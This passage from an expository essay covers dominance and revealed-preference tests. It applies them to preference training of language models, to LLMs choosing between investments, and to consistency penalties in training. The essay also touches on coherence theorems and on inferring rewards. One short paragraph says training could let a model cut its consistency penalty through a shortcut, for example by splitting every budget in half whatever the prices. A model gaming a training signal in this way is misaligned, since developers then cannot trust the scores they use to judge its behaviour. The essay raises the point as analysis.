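Bareilles and colleagues observed the same thing in real language models. They trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without training a separate reward model. After individual training steps, the preferred reply's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, as did the rejected reply's. The models not yet tuned to follow instructions behaved somewhat more as expected, but not consistently. Bareilles and colleagues give a condition that would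 guarantee that each score moves as expected, but consider it very unlikely to hold for language models because there are so many possible replies.

Even the theorem about gaps does not cover some training losses. IPO, for example, pulls the gap towards 1, so if y is already ahead by 2, another comparison in its favour can shrink the gap.

The theorem shows that a small addition of artificial wins moves the chosen pair in the right direction, but it does not cover the other pairs. In the one-parameter model, lowering θ shifts every option that depends on θ and can reverse a dominance pair that was previously in order, so all the dominance pairs are worth checking after training.

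### What more data achieves

If judges have a 60% chance of preferring x to y, the chance that y wins more often than x falls from about 17% after 10 comparisons to less than 2% after 100. Imposing dominance therefore makes little difference for one pair with plenty of data. It is harder to tell how much difference it makes when the options are unlimited and nobody sees the same pair twice.

Sun and colleagues show that a neural Bradley–Terry reward can learn the true reward differences under such conditions, if the embedding is known and the true reward is smooth enough. In one case, their bound on the prediction error shrinks as n^(−2/(2+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. With 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With 100 dimensions, the exponent is about −0.02, so the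 bound guarantees almost nothing for any realistic amount of data, although actual performance may be much better.

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study what an experimenter can learn about a subject's preferences without assuming a particular formula for the reward. The subject makes a series of choices, each between two options. After each choice, the experimenter picks any preference that fits all the choices so far. They ask whether these preferences must converge to the subject's own.

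Without restrictions, rewards that fit all of Bob's choices need not converge to his true preferences as he answers more questions. Suppose the options are numbers between 0 and 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and no question ever includes 0. Take a reward that equals 1 at option 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at some tiny number, and then rises steadily to 1 at option 1. If the tiny number is smaller than every option Bob has seen, this reward explains all his choices, yet it ties the worst option with the best. After more questions, the experimenter can use a still smaller number. Chambers and colleagues note that other sequences of preferences fit every choice and converge to total indifference, so the limit can be a constant reward even if the experimenter never picks one.

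Assuming that more is better excludes all of these. Convergence is guaranteed if the following hold:

- Bob's preference is continuous, ranks every pair, and respects strict dominance;
- whenever he finds x at least as good as y, y strictly better than z, and z at least as good as w, he also finds x at least as good as w, which is weaker than full transitivity;
- strict dominance survives small changes to both options, and every option has others arbitrarily close to it that dominate it and that it dominates;
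- the options in the questions come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and Bob eventually compares every two of them.

The set of options must also meet a technical condition, which baskets of goods and gambles over fixed prizes satisfy. If one basket has more of every good than another, it still does after a small enough change to either basket. This doesn't hold for a basket with more of one good and the same amount of the others, because a slight reduction in one of the others leaves it with less of that good. The experimenter therefore needs only the weaker assumption that more of everything is better. As the record grows, any preferences that satisfy these conditions and fit the record converge to Bob's own. Bob doesn't have to report ties, and the experimenter doesn't have to assume that the option he chose was strictly better than the one he rejected.

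The result extends to choices made with error. The questions are random, and Bob picks the option he prefers with a probability above one half, which can vary from pair to pair and is unknown to the experimenter. The experimenter picks the admissible preference that contradicts the fewest choices, much as the Houtman–Maks measure drops the fewest purchases. Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to Bob's preference in probability, as long as the questions can come from anywhere in the set of options and almost never include two that he finds equally good. No question has to be repeated, because a continuous preference ranks similar pairs the same way, so better choices on those pairs outweigh the errors on any one pair.

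Their general bound on how many questions this takes applies only to a class of preferences that can't fit every possible pattern of answers once there are enough questions. Preferences that only have to respect dominance don't meet this requirement. If none of a set of baskets dominates another, such a preference can rank them in any order, so it can explain any answers to questions that have no baskets in common. For these preferences, the theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate. Expected utility meets the requirement, but the bound is very loose. With three prizes and an error rate that stays clearly below one half, halving the allowed distance from Bob's true preference multiplies the bound by 65,536.

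Convergence also depends on Bob's preference respecting the assumed dominance relation. If x is assumed to dominate y but judges actually prefer y 60% of the time, a constrained Bradley–Terry fit of that pair will give a tie, however many comparisons they make. Adding five artificial wins for x would distort the fit less, since after 1,000 comparisons the fitted gap would be −0.39, close to the true −0.41.

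## Language models as choosers: testing repeated, noisy answers

Language models can make choices as well as learn from people's choices. Businesses now use them to negotiate and to advise households on saving, so it matters whether their choices respect dominance and whether any stable reward explains them. An analyst can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times at little cost. But the answers vary between repetitions and depend on details such as which option comes first, so the analyst needs tests that distinguish a real conflict from noise.

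### Asking a model to choose

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe two investments in a prompt, tell the model to reply with A or B only, and end with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token is the answer. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. It then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the token's logit and τ, the temperature, is a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. For the two labels this gives

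$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A - u_B)/\tau}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logits divided by the temperature as rewards. The analyst has to estimate the rewards when people choose, but can read the logits from a single run when a model's weights are public, so the answer probabilities have no sampling error. Anthropic and OpenAI don't reveal the logits for the models in the study, so Buchanan and Foster asked those models each dominance question 20 times, in separate sessions, and counted the answers. They set the temperature to 1; at 0, a model always writes the token with the highest logit, so repeating the question would add no information.

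Many models favour one position on the list, so the analyst asks every question in both orders. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are 2 when option x is labelled A and 1 when option y is. The model then picks A 88% of the time in the first order and 73% of the time in the second. If position adds the same amount to the log-odds of A in both orders, the position effect is half the sum, 1.5, and the preference for x over y is half the difference, 0.5. Without the position effect, the model would pick x about 62% of the time.

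### One dominance pair

Suppose x dominates y, but y wins 6 of 10 answers, with each order used five times. The hypothesis to test is that y's chance of winning is at most one half. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the best fit overall, 60%, with the best fit that satisfies the hypothesis, 50%:

$$2\left[\,6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\,\right] \approx 0.40.$$

The statistic is 0 if y, the dominated option, wins half the answers or fewer. For a chooser who is exactly indifferent, the statistic is 0 about half the time and otherwise roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the one-sided p-value is half the usual tail probability. If y wins 6 of 10 answers, the p-value is about 0.26. If y wins 60 of 100, the statistic is 4.03 and the p-value is about 0.02. Exact binomial calculations give 0.38 and 0.03, and are safer when there are few answers.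 Six wins in ten are therefore no reason to doubt that the model respects dominance, while 60 in 100 are fairly good evidence that it prefers the dominated option.

That evidence applies only to one prompt. Repeating the prompt more times gives more precise estimates of the answer probabilities for that wording but not for others, so it is usually better to spread the questions over several wordings.

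An analyst who tests 180 pairs at the 5% level should expect about nine false alarms from an indifferent chooser. One remedy is to add the pairs' statistics and test the sum. With two pairs and an indifferent chooser, the sum is zero a quarter of the time, follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom half the time, and follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom the remaining quarter. If the dominated option wins 60 of 100 in both pairs, the sum is 8.05 and the p-value is about 0.007.

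An indifferent model passes all these tests, so to show that a model prefers the dominating option, the analyst has to reverse the hypothesis and test whether x wins significantly more than half the time.

### Two menus with no option in common

The four rented servers are a harder test. Machine c strictly dominates b, and machine a strictly dominates d, so no ordering that respects dominance allows a customer to choose both b over a and d over c. Suppose a language model acts as the customer, answers each question 100 times, and chooses b over a 70 times and d over c 45 times. Each answer is reasonable on its own, so whether the answers conflict depends on why they vary.

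One possibility is that the model draws an ordering at random for each answer, always one that respects dominance, and with the same probabilities for both menus. No such ordering allows both b and d, even with ties. The orderings that lead to b and those that lead to d therefore don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to at most 1:

$$P(b \text{ over } a) + P(d \text{ over } c) \le 1.$$

Bradley–Terry rewards that respect dominance imply the same bound. If r(c) ≥ r(b) and r(a) ≥ r(d), then

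$$r(b) - r(a) \le r(c) - r(d).$$

The logistic function is increasing, so the chance of choosing b over a is at most the chance of choosing c over d, which is 1 minus the chance of choosing d over c. The same argument works for any increasing curve that gives even odds for equal rewards and treats the two options symmetrically.

The observed shares add up to 1.15. The standard error of the sum is

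$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.068,$$

so the excess of 0.15 is about 2.2 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.013. The likelihood-ratio test agrees. The best-fitting shares that satisfy the bound are 62.5% and 37.5%, which gives a statistic of 4.82 and a p-value of 0.014. With the same shares but only 20 answers to each question, the excess would be just one standard error.

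Looking only at the majority answers would miss the problem. The model usually chooses b over a and c over d, and the ordering c, b, a, d explains both choices while respecting dominance. Majority answers can also suggest a violation when the evidence for one is weak. If b and d each won 51 of 100, the majority answers would contradict dominance, but the excess over the bound would be only 0.3 standard errors.

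### The verdict depends on the noise

Taking the majority answer for each pair makes sense if the model has one fixed ordering and errs less than half the time on every pair, though its error rate may differ between pairs. Chambers and colleagues used this assumption for their convergence result. Here the error rates would be 30% for a and b, and 45% for c and d. Bradley–Terry rules out these rates because the language model should err least on c and d, which are the furthest apart in the ordering c, b, a, d.

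| Source of the variation | How often a strictly dominated option can win | Do shares of 70% and 45% fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A new monotone ordering for each answer | never | no |
| The same, with an occasional random answer | half of the random answers | no |
| Bradley–Terry with monotone rewards | less than half the time | no |
| One monotone ordering, a separate error rate for each pair | less than half the time | yes |

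Random answers don't loosen the bound, because they contribute one half to each of the two probabilities, for a total of 1. But they do matter for a single dominance pair. If the model chooses the dominated option even once in 100 answers, the first explanation is refuted, while the other three remain consistent with the result.

Economists face the same choice between noise models when they study people. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that adding independent errors to the utility of each gamble can have strange consequences. Take a chooser with the utility function

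$$u(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-rx}}{r},$$

where x is an amount in dollars and a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. The options are a certain $1 and an even chance of $3 or nothing. Suppose that the chance of taking the certain dollar is the logistic function of ten times the difference in expected utility. It is 86% when r is 2, but only 62% when r is 10, so the more cautious person gambles more often. As r grows, the utilities of all these amounts move closer together, and the errors decide more of the choices. An analyst who observes a 62% share can't tell whether r is 10 or about 0.6.

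The same model makes bad predictions about dominance. With r at 2, it implies that a person offered $3 or $2 takes the $2 about 48% of the time. In an experiment that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1998, people almost never chose the worse of two gambles when the dominance was easy to see. People buy dominated gambles more often when choosing from a budget line, but there they have to work out that a better gamble exists.

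Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to make r itself random, drawing one value for each answer and applying it to both options. A person then never takes $2 over $3, and greater caution always means fewer gambles. Buchanan and Foster keep the independent errors but avoid the first problem by choosing a reward that is linear in the risk parameter, so that raising the parameter always moves the gap between a safer and a riskier option in the same direction.

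With language models, position can also produce a false conflict. Suppose the model's rewards respect dominance, with b ahead of a by 0.85 and c ahead of d by 0.90. Position has no effect on the menu of a and b, but on the menu of c and d it adds 2.9 to the log-odds of whichever machine comes first. The model then takes b over a 70% of the time. It takes d over c 2% of the time when c comes first and 88% when d does, which averages to 45%. So asking in both orders and pooling the answers may not remove the false conflict if position matters more on some menus than on others. Calculating the log-odds separately for each order and then averaging them recovers c's true lead of 0.90 and removes the conflict.

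### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that answer without reasoning first, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each investment had an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation of 10% to 55%. One investment dominated another if it had a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation.

The test assumes that less risk is better, other things equal. This makes it different from first-order stochastic dominance, although that name appears once in the paper. Suppose returns are normally distributed, and compare an investment with a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% with one that has a mean return of 4% and a standard deviation of 40%. The first has less than a 1% chance of earning more than 30%, and the second has about a 26% chance, so someone who likes risk could reasonably prefer the second.

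The table shows some of the results. All scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Model | Dominance pairs in order | Triples without a cycle | Even split between identical options | Odds unchanged by a dominated third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
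| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

All twelve models scored 1.000 on dominance. This score alone is weak evidence, because a pair counts as correct even if the model favours the dominating option by only 51% to 49%. But the seven open-weight models favoured it by large margins. Their log-odds in dominance pairs averaged 6.1 after correcting for position, and at that value a model chooses the worse investment about once in 450 answers. These models also favoured the better investment in all 1,260 comparisons, whichever option came first.

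Position mattered much more when neither investment was clearly better. The open-weight models favoured the same label in both orders in 14% of the comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those between investments that their fitted rewards made equally good. Buchanan and Foster are right that position bias has no economic consequence when the options are identical, but in the 14% it decided choices between investments that differed. The size of the bias also varies a lot. For Qwen 3 (14B), the average effect on log-odds was about 1.4 in menus that involved a trade-off, while its score of 0.001 for identical investments corresponds to an effect of more than 7. Differences this large are enough to create the false conflict in the server example.

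The last column matters for the choice of noise model. Adding a third investment that is worse than both of the others should not change the odds between those two if Bradley–Terry rewards stay fixed, or if choices come from random monotone orderings, which never put the third investment on top. But Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. For most of the language models, neither account describes the variation well once the menu changes, even though the models respect dominance on each menu of two.

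To summarize each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the reward

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. All twelve models rewarded higher returns, and all had a positive β, between about 0.003 and 0.011. To see how much this range matters, compare a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier investment is better if β is below 0.0036. Qwen 3 (8B), at 0.0031, would take it, and Ministral 3 (8B), at 0.0114, would not. The formula respects dominance only within limits. With Ministral's β, a higher return lowers the reward once returns pass about 44%, well outside the range in the experiment.

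The wording of the prompt had little effect on whether the models respected dominance, but a large effect on their attitudes to risk. The open-weight models ordered every dominance pair correctly under three wordings. But the β for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 under the standard wording to 0.00015 when the same numbers appeared in a compact layout, which was enough to switch its choice in the example from the safer investment to the riskier one. A reward inferred from one prompt may therefore predict the model's choices poorly under another.

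### Models that reason first

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may choose differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on four axioms that together imply expected utility. To pass the completeness test, a model had to choose the same option whichever came first. For transitivity, it compared every pair in sets of three options. For continuity, it chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and it had to switch only once. For independence, its preference between two gambles had to stay the same when both were mixed with a third.

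Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. Tak and colleagues did not test dominance separately, but some of their questions test it indirectly. At the ends of the continuity test, the gamble pays either $10 or $30 for certain. In one independence question, both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. A model that respects dominance must prefer the $30 option with or without the shared chance of $10, so it can't fail this question. Tak and colleagues also told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so these questions show whether it can follow dominance under that instruction, not whether it would by default.

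Without that instruction, a model may not treat the money as a benefit to itself. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but it then answered $30. The answer respects dominance, though the reasoning suggests that the question was confusing. An analyst testing the model as an adviser should state in the prompt whose money it is.

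Buchanan and Foster tested four small models with reasoning and found that it did not remove their position bias. With reasoning, the average position effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and also rose in two other models. In Qwen 3 (8B), it changed from 0.31 to −1.14.

A model can satisfy the expected utility axioms and still violate dominance. The axioms require some utility function but don't require it to increase with money, so someone who always prefers the smaller amount satisfies all four. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms, though Andrews notes that later stress tests showed substantial incoherence and that the strength of the result is still disputed. An analyst can check whether a model's utilities rise with amounts by fitting a separate utility to each amount and testing neighbouring amounts as dominance pairs. Buchanan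 and Foster's positive estimates indicate that utility rises with expected returns, but they depend on assuming a particular formula.

### Models on a budget

The oldest of these results come from budgets. In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and it had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in each domain, higher than people in comparable experiments. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the tasks about risk and sharing with four newer models. Each model made 25 choices in a row, 100 times over. In the risk task it divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and a random draw decided which account paid out. The table gives the average efficiency index in this task:

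| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

In similar experiments with people, the average ranges from 0.881 to 0.980. The small models' scores depend heavily on the question format, so a low score may reflect the format more than their preferences. Personas had no significant effect on the index for any of the four models. By contrast, Andrews reports that a 2025 study by Wen found that roles such as "economist" made models considerably less consistent.

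A perfect score also doesn't show that a model takes the exchange rates into account. A model that put 50 points into each account every time, whatever the rates, would score exactly 1, because its choices would maximize the product of the two payoffs. The index does distinguish such a model from one that chooses at random. As with human gamblers, an index based on GARP alone doesn't test stochastic dominance.

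### Using the shortfall in training

Andrews proposes using such tests to train language models as well as to evaluate them. The developer generates choice problems automatically, collects the model's answers and penalizes the model according to how far they fall short of consistency, so nobody has to label the answers as good or bad. Because the underlying theorems are "if and only if" results, a model that passes satisfies everything the chosen standard of rationality implies for those answers.

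He discusses three penalties:

- For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index. The shopper who bought (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) would get a penalty of 1/3.
- For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, a bettor who stakes half a dollar against each gains 5 cents whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.05.
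- For gambles, the penalty measures how far the purchases are from maximizing expected utility, for some beliefs about the states and some increasing, concave utility. The test depends on which payoffs are larger than which. The index E is the largest fraction at which the purchases pass if a payoff counts as larger only when it is still larger after multiplication by E. If the shopper's two baskets were gambles, the conflict would depend on 4 being larger than 1, so E would be 1/4 and the penalty 3/4.

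The third test allows any beliefs about the odds, so it doesn't enforce stochastic dominance. A model that always spent 90% of its budget on heads tickets would pass even if it had been told the coin was fair, because a 90% belief in heads explains its choices. A developer who wants the model to respect the stated odds needs a test that uses them, such as the mirror-image version of GARP.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role in each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since its answers as a forecaster need not agree with its answers as a shopper. He also recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting any conflicts between the answers as violations, which would penalize the dependence on wording that Buchanan and Foster found.

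Training may reduce the penalty through a shortcut. A model that learned to split every budget in half, regardless of prices, would have a penalty of zero on purchases. The penalties also don't separate noise from conflict, so a model with a stable reward and somewhat random answers could lower its penalty just by making its answers less random.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two target rewards, one nearly risk-neutral (β = 0.0001) and one more cautious (β = 0.0045). They added penalties for, among other things, favouring a label and changing the odds when a dominated option appears. On menus the models had not seen, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. With the added penalties, the score for ignoring a dominated third option was 0.95 for the first model and 0.80 for the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.59 under an earlier training objective. Training can therefore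 make a model more consistent, at least on the kind of question it was trained on, but here the developer also chose the model's target reward.

Andrews's penalties don't do that, and he stresses that they can't replace other training signals. A model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. The two versions of Llama show a milder form of the problem. Both ordered every dominance pair correctly, but they would choose differently between the two investments from the earlier example. One would choose the 8% return with a standard deviation of 30%, and the other would choose the 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%. These choices can't both be right for the same saver, and no consistency test can determine which one is.

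## When more is not better: testing the dominance assumption itself

In every test so far, the analyst assumed a dominance relation. For resources such as money or computing time, we can derive part of this relation, and the derivation also shows where it can fail.

Suppose an agent has r units of a resource, and let O(r) be the set of outcomes it can reach with them. If discarding surplus costs nothing, an agent with a larger amount s can throw away s − r units and do whatever it could have done with r. Every old outcome is still reachable, so O(s) contains O(r). If u(o) is the agent's reward for outcome o, then r units are worth

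$$V(r) = \max_{o \in O(r)} u(o),$$

and V(s) is at least V(r), because a maximum can't fall when the set grows. This holds for any reward u. Conversely, if the agent could reach some outcome with r but not with s, an agent who cared only about that outcome would prefer r.

Extra units make an agent strictly better off only if they let it reach a better outcome, so an agent that could already reach its favourite outcome gains nothing from them.

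Without strict comparisons, total indifference again explains every record. The server customer who took b over a and d over c may have a program that needs only one unit of compute and one of storage. All four machines can run it, so the customer has no reason to prefer one over another.

The strict reading of choices still rules out some behavior. If someone takes $5 over $10 and considers the $10 worse, no reward with free disposal explains the choice. In general, the exact condition is the first half of monotone congruence, which is Richter's axiom with dominance facts allowed in the chain. The earlier proof still works because completing the ranking preserves both its weak and strict comparisons.

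Strict dominance requires a further assumption, such as that the agent can always exchange a bit more of the resource for something it wants. Uncertainty about future needs can also be enough. If an agent that maximizes expected reward has a 1% chance of needing a spare server that would then be worth $500, the server is worth $5 to it today.

### Satiation and ideal points

The server customer's choices are consistent only if the fourth unit of storage and the third unit of compute are both useless to them, or if the fourth unit of storage is unwelcome. If only the fourth unit of storage were useless, machines b and c would be equally good. But a would still be strictly better than d, so the chain b ≽ a ≻ d ≽ c would make b strictly better than c, which is a contradiction.

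When extra units of a resource are merely useless, the analyst can redescribe each option by its usable amount. If the customer can use at most 3 units of storage, c counts as having 3, and more usable storage is again strictly better. But choices between options above the limit then no longer test anything. The analyst also has to know the limits independently of the choices, because an analyst who fits them to the choices can set both to 1 and explain anything this customer does.

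Nishimura and colleagues consider a policymaker who takes positions on several issues and may have an ideal position, in which case more can be worse, because moving away from the ideal in any direction is a loss. If the analyst knows nothing else, each position dominates only itself. Every record of choices then passes the test under the weak reading, but a record can still violate Richter's congruence axiom under the strict reading.

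They repair this by finding a group whose views the policymaker always shares and using the group's ranking as the dominance relation. The ranking can be incomplete. For example, it may cover only the comparisons on which all members agree, in which case adding members can only weaken the test. A failed test may also just mean that the policymaker disagrees with the group.

With a single issue, we can assume instead that there is an unknown ideal point and that positions get worse as they move away from it on either side. Suppose the policymaker chooses between budgets of $1 billion and $2 billion, and then between $2 billion and $3 billion. "More is better" allows only one of the four possible pairs of choices. An unknown ideal point allows every pair except $1 billion followed by $3 billion, because preferring 1 to 2 puts the ideal below 2, which makes 3 worse than 2.

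### The polite guest

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of internally consistent choice "essentially confused". He argued that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. In one of his examples, a guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered.

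Both choices violate "bigger is better", although the guest may well like cake and want as much as manners allow. Without the dominance relation, the choices would pass on the weak reading, but so would any other choices. They would still fail on the strict reading, because the guest prefers small to medium on one plate and medium to small on the other.

A better repair is to describe each slice by its size and by whether it is the largest on the plate. Bigger is then better among slices that aren't the largest. The guest passes the test, and someone who takes the small slice when offered all three still fails. But a description that includes everything else on the plate is too detailed, because no option ever appears on two menus, so choices from different menus can't conflict unless the analyst assumes some dominance between the new options.

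In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) leave the options unchanged but remove from each menu those that a norm forbids. They then ask whether the chooser took the best of what remained. A choice reveals a preference only over permitted options. On the strict reading, some ordering explains the choices exactly when, on every menu, the chooser took each permitted option that is revealed preferred, directly or through a chain, to all the permitted options on that menu. If the norm forbids nothing, this is Richter's theorem.

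For the weak reading, we can apply cyclical consistency to the reduced menus. The plate with two slices then has only one permitted option, so the guest's choice there reveals nothing about taste. The plate with three slices has two permitted options, and the guest took the bigger one. If we know the norm in advance, the theory stays almost as testable, since "bigger is better" still predicts one slice from each plate. But Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid. An analyst who writes the norm after seeing the choices can forbid everything the guest left behind, so any record of choices would pass the test.

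The norm also has to refer to something other guests care about. Bossert and Suzumura criticize an earlier model in which the guest avoids their own favorite. If the fruit basket holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples has no reason to leave the apple, because everyone else may prefer oranges.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu provides information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Describing the options by their consequences helps here, because staying at home then ranks above "tea at a house with cocaine" but below "tea at a house that is probably free of drugs". The analyst must then judge what the person learns from each menu, and a wrong judgment can create or hide a conflict.

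### Resources that cost something to keep

Suppose a shop can sell at most 3 units of stock, at $10 each, and pays $2 to store each unit. With three units, it earns $24 after storage. A fourth would reduce this to $22, or to $23 if the shop can have it removed for $1. The free-disposal argument fails here because even removing the fourth unit leaves the shop worse off by the $1 disposal cost.

We can restore dominance by including money in the description of each option. Four units and $1 are at least as good as three units, because the shop can use the $1 to have the extra unit removed. Four units and $2 are strictly better than three if the shop always wants more money. Choosing three units over four units and $2 is therefore still a violation, but choosing three over four alone is not. The analyst needs an upper limit on the cost of disposal, and a higher limit means that dominance ranks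 fewer pairs. With a limit of $5, for example, it no longer ranks four units and $2 against three units.

More storage can also be worse. If the server customer has to back up every unit each night, the fourth unit may add more work than it is worth, which would explain why the customer chose b over a and d over c.

### When an extra option hurts

Suppose a firm earns $10 million as long as a rival stays out of its market. If the rival enters, the firm can only start a price war, which leaves the firm with $2 million and the rival with a loss of $1 million. The rival therefore stays out. Then the firm becomes able to share the market, which would give it $5 million and the rival $3 million. The firm would now rather share than fight if the rival entered. The rival can predict this, so it enters, and the new option costs the firm $5 million.

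The firm can still do everything it could do before, but it can no longer reach the outcome in which the rival stays out, because that depends on the rival. If the firm could publicly and permanently give up the option before the rival decides, free disposal would hold again. The argument also holds if the rival never learns about the option. An analyst can therefore limit the dominance relation to resources that are secret or that the agent can visibly give up, but this leaves all other resources unranked.

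The analyst can instead describe each set of abilities by the profit it leads to. A firm that turns down the ability to share is then choosing $10 million over $5 million, which respects dominance. But working out the profits requires predicting the rival's response, so a failed test may mean only that the prediction was wrong.

### Money as a measuring stick

Coherence theorems are supposed to show that an agent who can't be described as maximizing expected utility will follow a strategy that another available strategy dominates. A common objection is that every system maximizes some utility function, for example one that is highest for whatever the system actually does. John Wentworth replies that the theorems are not trivial because they depend on a resource of which more is always better, which he calls a measuring stick of utility.

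His example is someone who pays to change an anchovy pizza for pepperoni, pepperoni for mushroom, and mushroom for anchovy. If each change costs $1 and the person starts with $10, the options are pairs of a topping and an amount of money:

$$(\text{anchovy}, 7) \succeq (\text{mushroom}, 8) \succeq (\text{pepperoni}, 9) \succeq (\text{anchovy}, 10).$$

Ranking the four pairs from left to right explains all three choices. This ranking fails only if more money with the same topping is strictly better, because the last pair then dominates the first. This is cyclical consistency, with the strict comparison coming from money.

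If choices reveal strict preferences, we can detect the cycle without any money, because Richter's axiom already rules it out. But if they reveal only weak preferences, someone who swaps toppings for free might like all three equally, and only the payments show a conflict.

Others object that money is worth less to people who already have a lot of it. This matters if the amount paid is supposed to measure how much better one topping is. But detecting the conflict only requires that people prefer more money to less, even if each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

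A more serious objection is that resources help only the agent who controls them. Extra energy controlled by an enemy is bad for you, and people often care more about their wealth relative to others than about the total. The dominance relation should then compare the amounts the agent controls while holding everyone else's amounts fixed, which leaves many real choices unranked.

Wentworth accepts that some systems may maximize a utility that doesn't rise with resources. A rock, for example, could count as maximizing its success at being a rock. He argues that we mostly care about systems that steer the world towards particular outcomes, and that money and energy are useful for almost any such purpose. He calls this argument intuitive rather than mathematical, and says that how to recognize a resource in a world with unfamiliar physics is an open problem. The tests also require a stronger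 assumption than usefulness for most purposes, namely that more is strictly better for the agent in question.

*There are no coherence theorems* rejects an earlier step in the arguments, claiming that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. The results on monotone rationalizability don't show this either, because an ordering can respect dominance without having the expected utility form. Polisson and colleagues demonstrated this with a constructed example of three purchases.

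### Separating tastes from errors

So far, every chooser who took less has had a reason for it, but a chooser could also want more and take less by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π, and so has nothing more to learn from watching, looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

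Every reward belongs to such a pair, because some planner produces π whatever the reward is. Three of the pairs are especially simple:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with the planner that always produces π;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest.

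Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair of planner and reward. Any pair that fits can generate π, and a few more lines of code turn π into each of the three pairs above, so these are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't tell from the simplest explanation whether a person loves or hates what they pursue. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

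They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which the data can't supply. Strict dominance is one such assumption, and it rules out the constant reward. It also rules out the reversed reward if the true reward respects dominance, because the reversed reward then ranks y above x whenever x ▷ y. It even rules out the reward that gives 1 to whatever the person chooses and 0 to everything else, provided that in some situation one rejected option dominated another, since both would get 0.

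But it leaves every other reward that respects dominance. The dominance relation restricts the reward but doesn't restrict the customer's mistakes, so with no assumption about the planner, all 13 orderings of the four servers that respect dominance remain possible whatever the customer does. The choice of b over a reduced them to 2 only because we also assumed that the chosen machine was among the best on its menu.

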